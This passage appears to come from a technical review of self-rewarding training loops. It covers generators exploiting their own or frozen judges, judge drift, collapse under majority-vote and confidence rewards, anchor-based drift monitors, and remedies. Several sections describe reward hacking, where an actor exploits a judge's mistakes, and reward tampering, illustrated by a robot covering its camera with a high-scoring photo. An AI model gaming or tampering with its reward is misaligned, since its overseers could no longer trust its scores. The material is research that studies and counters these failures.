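Freezing the judge protects its weights from training, but as the actor changes, the actor produces pictures unlike those on which the judge was accurate. Chen and Pan found that the Spearman correlation between the frozen judge's scores and the panel's scores on the actor's current pictures fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. A correlation of 1 means that two judges rank everything in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

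The same frozen judge still scored 0.812 on the old probe pictures, so a developer checking only the probe would have concluded that nothing was wrong. Part of the fall may be statistical, because once the actor scores highly on everything, the judge has fewer differences to rank. Either way, the judge could no longer give the actor much useful feedback.

One response is to update the judge periodically, which Chen and Pan tried over five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Between rounds, they trained the judge on its own labels for the actor's latest pictures, then froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first update but only 0.19 after the fourth, and it fell again within each round. This is probably because the judge's labels contain the same mistakes that the actor has learned to exploit, so training on those labels does not correct them.

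Some frozen judges stay useful for longer than this. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a frozen judge much larger than the actor. The judge was still helping at the end of a short run, when the actor's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8% between the last two checkpoints.

### The repair: a locked judge and a few outside scores

Chen and Pan address the two faults separately. To stop training from changing the judge, they let it follow the actor for 250 steps and then froze it, which removed 89% of the extra gap in the table above. They intended the 250 steps to help the judge keep up with the actor, but this seems to have gained little, since a judge frozen from the start ended with almost the same loss in panel score.

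Locking the judge does not prevent exploitation, so the repair also sends about 1 picture in 16 to the outside panel. The unlocked judge no longer sets the reward, but it helps choose these pictures. The actor makes 12 pictures per prompt, and for each one the method subtracts the locked judge's score from the unlocked judge's. If the differences are unusually large, the panel scores the three pictures whose scores the unlocked judge has inflated most, and the panel's scores replace the self-scores. The method also estimates how much to correct a self-score for a given difference, and it corrects the scores of the other nine pictures accordingly.

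The locked judge also scores each picture at four levels of added noise and sums the results. This makes it harder to fool, because a picture must still fit the prompt when it is partly obscured.

| Source of reward | Scale-RAE: GenEval | Scale-RAE: DPG-Bench | Show-o2: GenEval | Show-o2: DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | 76.9 | 73.0 | 85.0 |
| Locked judge only | 44.9 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
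| Locked judge, panel scores 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 | 75.5 | 85.5 |
| Full method, panel scores 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 | 79.2 | 86.5 |
| Panel scores every picture | 51.5 | 77.8 | 74.3 | 85.2 |
| Separate 7-billion-parameter judge scores every picture | 56.0 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 85.9 |

Show-o2 is a second generator with a different design. On both generators, training with the locked judge alone made the model worse than no training, and the full method beat training with a separate judge that scored every picture. On Scale-RAE, the full method was also faster, taking 2.9 seconds per training step compared with 10.4 for the separate judge.

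The outside scores made the largest difference. On Scale-RAE, adding them to the locked judge raised GenEval by 9.5 points, and the rest of the method added 5.8. The scores come from a panel of models built to predict human preferences, so the repaired loop is no longer purely self-rewarding. It also receives small amounts of new outside information about what people like.

More of that information did not always help. When the panel scored every picture, its scores rose far more than under the full method (1.39 against 0.34), but GenEval reached only 51.5, apparently because the actor had started to exploit the panel.

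Both halves of the repair were needed. With a fully shared judge, panel scores fell noticeably even when the panel scored a quarter of the pictures, but with a locked judge, scoring 1 in 16 was enough to prevent most of the fall. Chen and Pan also tried the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Settings weak enough to let the actor learn did not protect quality, and stronger ones stopped the learning. The exploited pictures were already fairly typical for the starting model, so a penalty on unusual pictures had little effect on them.

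### What is known about text

Nobody appears to have published the same comparison of a shared and a frozen judge, in otherwise identical runs, for a language model. Chen and Pan argue that the mechanism and most of the repair carry over to any generator whose judge shares trainable weights, but the size of the effect may not. Their judge gives its verdict in a single word, while many text judges reason first. A language model also uses the same skill, writing, in both roles, so training in one role could help the other more, or disrupt it more.

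Researchers who work on text models often avoid the issue by freezing the judge. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the initial actor as the judge so that the feedback stays consistent. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts Yuan and colleagues' scheme as a baseline and also freezes the judge, a Qwen3.5-9B model.

In the mathematics loop that Zhou studied, the judge shared the actor's weights, but a frozen copy of the judge already accepted 89% of the trained actor's wrong answers. Changes to the judge could have raised that rate by at most 11 points, so exploitation of the judge was the main problem, as it was for GenEval in the image generator.

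The best evidence that a judge can improve during training comes from J-Zero. After each of ten training iterations, Chu and colleagues tested its judge on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy rose at every step, from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain was largest on chat (3.70 points) and negligible on safety questions, where the judge was already near the maximum score.

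The gain of 1.34 points is small, but accuracy rose more on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the better answer is plainly written and the worse one is more elaborate. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, while on easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate, it fell slightly, from 97.40% to 96.66%. We would expect this if the judge had come to rely less on polish, which would be useful because polish is one of the easiest things for an actor to exploit.

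J-Zero is still compatible with the image experiment because its judge is a separate reward model. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, is built on Llama 3.1 and judges a Qwen3 actor. It changes only when the developer trains it, for eight steps per iteration.

Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as working from "zero data". This is true of the loop, which takes in no outside prompts or labels, but the judge had already learned from outside preference data, and the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training. They leave a judge built from the same base model as the actor to future work.

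The source of the labels probably explains why J-Zero's judge kept improving while the updates to the image generator's judge failed. Developers retrained both judges on the actor's latest outputs. Chen and Pan's image judge learned from its own labels and recovered less each time. J-Zero's judge learned from pairs ranked by how the answers were made, and it kept improving even though some of those labels were wrong. The two systems differ in too many other ways to prove that the labels made the difference, but training a judge on its own labels provides no obvious way to detect its mistakes.

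### Does training reward a lenient judge?

In the standard loops, the model gains nothing by becoming a more lenient judge, even if this happens in run after run. With DPO, the current judge scores the answers before the update begins, and the next judge's scores are not in the loss. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the size of the score difference, which DPO ignores, but it also calculates that difference with the model from before the update, and any inflation common to both answers cancels.

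If two updates change the probabilities of the answers in the same way, but the second also makes the judge half a point more generous, both have the same loss. Training therefore does not directly push the judge toward leniency, though the judge can still become more lenient as a side effect.

The reinforcement-learning version has one more step. If the reward $R_\theta(y)$ depends on the weights, the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

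$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

When one model both answers and judges, the gradient of its expected score has two parts. One makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the other makes the judge give higher scores to the same answers. A stop-gradient on the score removes the second part, so training no longer directly pushes the judge towards leniency.

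Keeping the second part of the gradient can be useful. *REAL* (2026), a method for training judges, lets the reward depend on the model's own predicted scores and includes the corresponding gradient. Its reward measures how close the prediction is to a known correct score, so changing the judge to raise the reward makes it more accurate. But a self-rewarding loop has no correct score, so the same term would push the judge towards giving everything full marks.

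In reward tampering, the agent has a real incentive to corrupt its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analysed the problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and Chen and Pan characterize it as an agent corrupting a reward channel that is separate from itself. For example, a robot that earns points from a camera might learn to cover the lens with a photograph of a high-scoring scene. Training reinforces this action because it raises the robot's later reward. In a self-rewarding loop, an answer is scored by the judge that exists when it is written, so it gets no credit for making the next judge more generous.

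A developer could create that incentive in several ways, some of them by accident. One is to let the gradient flow through the judge's score. Another is to reward the model for the later effects of its updates, so that an answer that makes the next judge more lenient earns part of the extra reward. A third is to select among runs, outside the training algorithm. If a developer runs the loop ten times and keeps the checkpoint with the highest self-score, they are more likely to pick a run in which the judge happened to become more lenient, even though no single run rewarded that change.

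The fourth way is to make verdicts part of the output that training rewards. Wu and colleagues' meta-judge did this by selecting verdicts for training and preferring those with higher scores. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a subtler case in models with only 1 to 16 million parameters that multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The model proposes a step, marks it right or wrong, and tries again if it marked it wrong. An outside program rewards only a correct final answer, so the model gains nothing directly from marking its own steps right.

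Even so, reinforcement learning on multiplication made the models reject fewer correct steps and accept more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues call this an "optimistic bias" and trace it to the limited number of attempts. An invented example shows how the bias can help. Suppose a problem needs ten correct steps, and the model gets 80% of its proposals right and has 15 attempts in all. A strict model that rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts 10% of wrong ones usually runs out of attempts, and solves the problem only about 24% of the time. A more lenient model that rejects 10% of correct steps and accepts 15% of wrong ones is more likely to let an error through, but solves the problem about 57% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the strict model would do better, solving the problem 70% of the time compared with 66% for the lenient one.

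This leniency makes sense given the reward, but it would be a problem in a model that later judged its own answers for training. The models were tiny and did not process ordinary language, so the results show that such an incentive can have this effect, but not how common it is.

The right fix depends on whether leniency is a side effect of training or something training rewards. Locking the judge's weights removes the cause of a side effect without taking away anything the actor was being trained to get. But if training rewards leniency, blocking one way of getting it leaves the reward in place, and the actor may learn another. Until it is fixed, a side effect can be just as harmful. In the image generator, the judge got worse in all five seeds even though training didn't reward it for getting worse.

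### Attributing a change to the actor or the judge

Companies that monitor a product with a language-model judge face a similar problem. If the scores fall, the product may have got worse, or the supplier may have changed the judge without telling anyone. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tells these cases apart with a fixed set of human-scored items, called "anchors". The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals, and if the gap between its scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

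Because scores are noisy, someone who tests for a change after every new score will eventually see one by chance. Li found that a standard test, repeated this way at the usual 5% level, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. A developer who tests every checkpoint of a long training run has the same problem.

Li's solution works like a series of bets. To detect a more generous judge, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

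$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - q_0),$$

where $g_i$ is the latest gap between judge and human, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $q_0$ is the average gap at the start, and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before it sees the score. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1 and the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. A second series of bets watches for a stricter judge.

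Another, similar monitor tracks the product's scores. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set period after the product monitor does, the method attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product monitor's alarm unreliable. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified the change correctly in all 60 runs, although scores had shifted by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a stricter prompt disturbed both monitors, the method correctly identified the judge as the source in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs when Li repeated the test on summaries.

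A self-rewarding loop can use anchors in the same way, with human-scored answers that never enter training. But Li's method identifies a single cause, while the actor and the judge in a loop usually change together. To measure how much each contributed, a developer needs the four-way comparison, in which the old and new judges each score the old and new answers.

The average gap on the anchors shows whether the judge has become lenient, but it can miss a decline in the judge's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The AUC on Chen and Pan's probe detects that decline but can miss leniency. Human-scored anchors let the developer check for both, because an AUC can be calculated from the same scores.

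Even then, the anchors show only that the judge changed, not why. In Li's setting, the cause is usually a new version or a new prompt. In a loop with shared weights, the cause may be the actor's training. To confirm this, a developer has to repeat the run with the judge frozen and everything else the same.

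## Rewards from agreement and confidence, and why gains level off

Some self-rewarding loops score answers without a written verdict. The model answers each question several times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the model's most common answer or if the model assigns it a high probability. Answers are therefore judged against the model's own distribution of answers, so any change in how the model answers also changes the standard.

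In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) sort these rewards into two families. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. Confidence rewards work on any text. Some use the probability the model assigns to its own answer, and others use entropy, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens.

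### Eight samples and a wrong majority

A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before? The answer is $50, but adding 20% to the sale price gives a tempting $48, and taking off another 20% incorrectly gives $32. Suppose a model answers this question eight times, with the answers split as shown below. The frequency reward, a softer version of the vote, gives each answer a score equal to the share of samples that agree with it. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages under each reward.

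| Answer | Samples | Majority reward | Frequency reward | Advantage, majority | Advantage, frequency | Advantage, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.77 | −0.77 |
| $50 | 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −1.00 | −0.26 | +1.29 |
| $32 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | −1.00 | −2.32 | −0.77 |

Majority voting makes the answer $48 more likely and penalizes the correct answer, $50, as much as $32. The frequency reward penalizes $50 less, but it also reinforces $48.

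He and colleagues work out where repeated updates lead. If the majority answer has probability $p$, the ideal update under the usual penalty for moving away from the current model gives it

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, the probability of $48 goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three such updates, while that of $50 falls from 37.5% to 20%, 9% and 4%. Real training steps cover only part of this distance each time. The self-score, which here is the average agreement among samples, rises throughout.

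They prove that the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update makes that answer more likely. Keeping the majority answer the same requires many samples. With a 4–3 split, $50 could easily have been the majority answer in another draw of eight, and the same process would then have taught the model the right answer.

In practice, training usually reinforces the model's initial preference. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, the model became more confident, but its answer stayed right or wrong as it had been before training. Two of the other answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

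### Early gains, then one answer to every question

Majority voting can still raise accuracy a great deal, because on many questions the most common answer is right. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 answers per question, and tested it on three sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on. Accuracy peaked at about double the starting model's. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the accuracy from training on the true answers.

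The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On this set, the loop's performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final performance of training with true answers. Accuracy then fell sharply while the self-reward jumped. The model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because eight or 32 copies of one answer always agree.

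Shafayat and colleagues also tried taking the majority votes once, from the starting model, and storing them as fixed labels. Training was much more stable, and the model performed about as well as when the labels were updated during training. Stored labels differ from question to question, so a model that always gives the same answer no longer earns full marks. Training still rewards a wrong answer when the stored label is wrong, but the labels can't shift to match the model's current answers.

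Other rewards cause other forms of collapse. He et al. compared five rewards on the same training problems, and performance rose and then fell under nearly all the settings they tried. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens together have a probability of 0.35 and twenty have 0.12, so stopping early earns a higher reward. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. With majority voting, performance declined more slowly, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

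### Why more questions can make collapse likelier

If training only pushed the answers to each question towards their own initial majority, the model would give many different answers, some of them wrong. Something else must pull all the questions towards the same answer. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) attributes this pull to the weights that the questions share. Ding starts from a result by He and colleagues, who, by Ding's account, found training stable on up to 128 questions but saw reward and accuracy diverge with 512 or more.

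In Ding's simplest model, each of $N$ questions has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to question $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only question $i$, while $v$ shifts all the questions in the same direction, as a general bias toward one number might. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of this shared shift. Each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training, but $v$ is trained on every question. With more questions, the individual preferences take longer to become fixed, so a small accidental shift in $v$ has more time to grow.

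Collapse becomes likely when the number of questions passes roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain, and 2.6 is a constant fitted to simulations. For a model that initially gives its preferred answers 62% probability, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the formula gives about 500 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. If the model starts above 79% on every question, a small shared shift dies away however many questions there are.

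Ding then trained a small Transformer to decide which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version that cancelled any shift common to all inputs never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added a shared shift back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory was poor at identifying which cases were safe from collapse. Its best forecasts, made from the untrained network, correctly put the chance of collapse above or below 50% in 71% of cases, and most of the errors were collapses it had not predicted.

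Rewarding the network for keeping the two answers balanced across questions stopped it from always giving the same one. Accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on another pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who checks only whether the answers still vary would miss the drop in accuracy.

### Noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure three separate faults in a self-reward. Let $r_i$ be the reward that answer $i$ actually receives, $r_i^*$ the reward an answer key would give it, and $\tilde r_i$ the reward it would receive from the samples of the model that wrote it, using that model's own scoring rule. For $n$ answers to a question, the first two measures are

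$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|.$$

The first is reward noise, the average error in the reward. On the shirt question, majority voting wrongly rewards four answers and wrongly fails to reward three, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.875. The frequency reward lowers it to 0.5. The second is policy-reward coupling, which is 1 when the reward depends only on the model's own samples. Ordinary majority voting always has a coupling of 1, whether the majority is right or wrong.

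The third measure, over-reward skew, compares the two kinds of error:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

FN is the total reward withheld from right answers, FP is the total given to wrong ones, and $a$ is the share of answers that are right. If errors were equally common among right and wrong answers, the two fractions would be equal. A negative value means the errors tend to over-reward answers.

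The skew is easier to see over several questions than on one. For the shirt question alone it is 3/4 − 3/5, or +0.15, slightly in the opposite direction, because the vote rejects every right answer. Adding a question that seven of the eight samples get right, and on which the vote makes no errors, leaves FN/FP at 3/4 but brings the totals to 10 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The skew is then 0.75 − 1.67, or −0.92. Overall, majority voting rarely rejects a right answer, and most of its errors reward wrong ones.

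These faults normally occur together. To vary them separately, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems with known answers and corrupted the true rewards. They flipped rewards at random to control the noise, chose which kind of error to introduce to control the skew, and tied the rewards to the model's current predictions to control the coupling.

More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond some level training collapsed. At the same noise level, over-reward did more harm than under-reward. Stronger coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt on those where the majority was wrong.

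A second experiment repaired the rewards of an ordinary majority-vote run.

| Errors corrected during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because over-rewards were more common, so correcting all of them removes more noise. But the shirt question suggests why they matter so much. If the developer corrects the over-rewards, all eight answers get 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. If the developer corrects only the under-rewards, the $50 answers gain, but so do the $48 ones. Skipping questions with a wrong majority would therefore prevent most of the damage, but it is hard to know which questions those are.

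### Voting with two models

Tan and colleagues weaken the coupling by pooling votes. Two copies of the model each write eight answers to a question, and the reward depends on all sixteen. The copies train on different questions, so their mistakes gradually diverge. The reward is close to a hard majority vote when confidence in the pooled vote is high, and closer to the frequency version when it is low. The method also trains on fewer of the majority's answers when confidence is low. At the end, it merges the copies into one model.

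With Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, the averages over six mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own verdicts as a judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best self-rewarding baseline | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Pooled vote | 37.5% | 52.8% |
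| True labels | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The pooled vote scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the best self-rewarding baseline (a 6.2% relative gain) and 1.4 points lower than training with true labels (3.6% in relative terms). The gap with true labels was far larger on the synthetic arithmetic problems, where the pooled vote reached only 71.5% even with four copies, compared with 93.2% for true labels.

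Two copies of one model also share many of their original mistakes, as the panels of written-verdict judges did in Zhou's experiments. If both copies wrongly answer that the shirt cost $48, pooling their votes doesn't correct the error. During training, the majority vote was at most about 5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy, and by the end it was only 2 points more accurate.

In the second row, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own written verdicts left it performing well below where it started, although the same kind of reward raised accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 41.5% to 48.3%. The model was built to solve mathematics problems and may have been a poor judge, so the result doesn't show which of the two approaches is better in general.

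### Rewarding rare answers

Another way to prevent collapse is to encourage exploration, which here means keeping some probability on answers other than the favourite. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong this encouragement must be. They find that when it is weak, only collapsed models are stable, and when it is strong, only models that spread their probability over many answers are stable. In between, the result depends on where the model starts.

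They calculate the boundaries exactly for a simple case, in which the reward for an answer is its own probability and exploration pulls the model towards giving all $n$ answers equal probability. The boundaries are $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$. With ten answers, the model is certain to collapse from almost any starting point if the pull is weaker than 0.1, and cannot collapse if the pull is stronger than about 0.28.

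For majority voting, they study a bonus for rare answers. In a group of $n$ samples, an answer that appears $k$ times earns an extra $-b\log(k/n)$. Consider a group on the brink of collapse, with $n-1$ copies of the favourite and one other answer. The favourite earns 1 from the vote, but the bonus pays the other answer $b\log(n-1)$ more than it pays the favourite. The rare answer therefore comes out ahead only if

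$$b > \frac{1}{\log(n-1)}.$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514 if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. That division magnifies the reward for agreement when nearly all the samples agree, so a bonus added afterwards has to be two to three times larger.

Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the model's answers had collapsed onto a single one after 200 steps on 66–79% of the problems they tracked. Adding a bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while adding it after the division left it at 62–77%.

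| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers right | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all the gain in single-answer accuracy. When a separate model picked the best of 32 answers, the untrained model beat both trained ones.

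This kind of exploration also cannot correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single question, any method that treats all answers alike preserves their order of probability. In the shirt example, a bonus of 0.6 brings the total rewards to about 1.42 for $48, 0.59 for $50 and 1.25 for $32. The rarer wrong answer gains more than the right one because the bonus depends only on how often an answer appears.

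### What is left to learn once the samples agree

These results suggest one reason why gains level off. In 2024, Huang, Block and colleagues described self-improvement as "sharpening", in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already rates highly. A paper by He and colleagues extends this account to agreement and confidence rewards in general. Sharpening can make a model give its best answer reliably instead of occasionally, but after that, further sharpening adds little.

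The arithmetic experiment of Tan and colleagues shows how quickly the room for improvement can run out. Before training, the model got 41.5% of its answers right, but for 89.2% of the problems at least one of 16 attempts was right. Training with majority voting raised accuracy to 57.4% but cut the share of problems with at least one right attempt to 60.2%. The gap shrank from 48 points to 3, so the model now consistently either succeeded or failed on almost every problem. Training with true labels raised the two figures to 93.2% and 95.5%, so the problems themselves weren't the limit.

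In 2024, Song and colleagues formalized a related limit called the generation-verification gap. Shafayat and colleagues describe it as the advantage a model has when checking an answer is easier than producing one. For majority voting, a natural measure of the gap is how much more often the majority answer is right than a single sample. Suppose single samples are right 50% of the time and majority answers 62%. If training makes the model always give its initial majority answer to each question, accuracy rises to 62% and stops. All the samples then agree, so another vote can't improve on any one of them.

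Models can exceed this ceiling because learning on one question can help with another. He et al. trained a model separately on each of six problems where its highest-reward answer was usually wrong, and each time it went from wrong to right on two other problems. This transfer depends on the model's confidence favoring correct answers on the new problems, and it didn't prevent the eventual decline in their longer runs.

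In a loop with written verdicts, the corresponding gap is how much better the judge's picks are than the actor's average answer. This gap can be large, as when a smaller model learned from GPT-4o to solve integrals that GPT-4o itself often failed to solve. It was almost zero in Zhou's programming test, where picking the highest-rated of 16 programs barely helped.

### Winning and losing answers that become alike

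Gains can also level off because the preference pairs become less informative. Ties at the top of the scale leave a loop with no pair at all, but even when the judge does separate two answers, the difference between them may be too slight to teach much. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which measured the ninefold fall in the score gap, derives the effect from the gradient of the DPO loss:

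$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and the factor in round brackets lies between 0 and 1. The square bracket is the difference between the direction that makes the winner more likely and the direction that makes the loser more likely. If the answers are close paraphrases, these directions are nearly the same and almost cancel. The paper proves that the size of the square bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the representations converge.

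The remedy takes losing answers from the initial model, as described earlier, and winning answers from a later one. Training the current model on pairs with the old losers produces a temporary "future" model, which writes another set of answers. If the current model scores one of these above its own best answer, the new answer becomes the winner. Training then restarts from the current model, using the improved pairs.

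With Llama-3.1-8B, two rounds of this method reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for four rounds of the ordinary loop, which took about the same computation. Most of the benefit came from using the older model's answers as the rejected ones, since four rounds without the future model reached 29.1%, although the full method kept a small lead after adjusting for answer length. Accuracy on the GSM8K word problems also rose, from 53.0% to 56.3%, so the improvement wasn't limited to the GPT-4o judge's ratings.

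However, the ordinary loop still improved in its fourth round, from 17.1% to 19.7%, and it raised GSM8K accuracy to 55.0%. The shrinking gap evidently weakened training without stopping it. One possible reason is that common optimizers such as Adam rescale small gradients, so similar answers may make updates noisier before making them smaller.

Both the ordinary loop and the temporal one did better when a separate 13-billion-parameter judge chose the pairs, so the model's own judgment was also limiting them.

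### What the convergence theorem proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a more optimistic theory, in which repeated rounds overcome a weak start. Its reward is the answer's log-probability, $\log \pi_t(y\mid x)$, rather than a written verdict, so the theorem is about how concentrated the model's answers become.

Let $y_t^*$ be the answer that the model in round $t$ considers likeliest. The paper measures how uncertain the model is by

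$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*\mid x)}\right].$$

If the most likely answer to every prompt has a probability of 1%, $\kappa_t$ is 100. Long answers make it much larger. If each of an answer's 100 tokens has a probability of at most 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below 0.00003, and $\kappa_t$ exceeds 37,000.

The first result limits what a single round can do. With $n$ training examples, there are cases in which any method leaves the likeliest answer with at most 50% probability on a share of prompts of at least roughly

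$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. If $\kappa_0\log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, one round can't be relied on to make the model confident. This is a worst case, so it doesn't mean that every uncertain model will fail.

The result for $T$ rounds rests on several assumptions. Training must be able to represent the ideal updated model. The likeliest answer must have a probability of at least $c$ for every prompt in every round, and its log-probability must exceed the runner-up's by at least $\gamma$. The setting $\beta$ must also be small enough for the number of examples. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

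$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + s^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Once the second term is negligible, the bound is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many examples in each round roughly halves it. The second term represents the effect of a weak start, and because $s$ is below 1, it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper gives this decay as the reason self-rewarding works and notes that it matches the pattern of fast early gains followed by a plateau.

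But under these assumptions, going from one round to infinitely many improves the stated bound by at most a factor of two. The minimum probability $c$ applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the second term in the brackets can't be larger than the first. A very weak starting model makes $c$ tiny, so the first term is also large, and more rounds don't remove it.

A more basic limit is that the bound doesn't depend on correctness. $y_T^*$ is the answer the final model ranks highest, whether or not it is right. A model that is certain the shirt cost $48 fully satisfies the guarantee, and so does one that gives the same answer to every question, as the model of Shafayat and colleagues nearly did. The result guarantees confidence, which those collapsed models also had, although the paper describes it as a safeguard against collapse.

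For a loop with written verdicts, the theorem shows at most what would happen if the judge's scores followed the model's own probabilities. A judge that checks an answer against criteria can score a likely answer low and an unlikely one high, and its scoring can change as the shared weights change. The proof does not include the judge's false-positive rate or any measure of its leniency. A theorem guaranteeing that a judging loop produces better answers would need an assumption about how often the judge prefers the better of two answers, and about whether it continues to do so as training changes it.

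## Ways to hold the judge to its standard

A developer can stop a judge's standard from slipping by holding something steady, such as the judge's weights or its ranking of the same answers, or by bringing in information from outside the loop, such as human labels. Several remedies for language models use only the first method, since doing without labels is much of the appeal of self-rewarding.

### A world with 4,096 possible answers

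Remedies are hard to compare fairly on language models because nobody can check every answer a model might write. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, shrank the task until that was possible. Each answer is a string of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, which gives 4,096 possible answers, each with a known true quality. The actor and judge are small, separate neural networks. Sarr first trained the judge to be partly accurate, then kept updating it on the actor's answers.

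In the basic loop, the actor improved in the first iteration and then almost stopped. By the third iteration, it was writing nearly the same answer every time. The judge's scores kept rising while their correlation with true quality fell. Sarr then tried several remedies.

| Treatment of the judge | True labels used in the loop | Final quality | Judge's correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
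| Updated along with the actor | None | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | None | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten actor updates | None | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with periodic correction | A 5% sample | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | None | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Periodic reset to the starting judge | None | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Continuous correction | Direct access to true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

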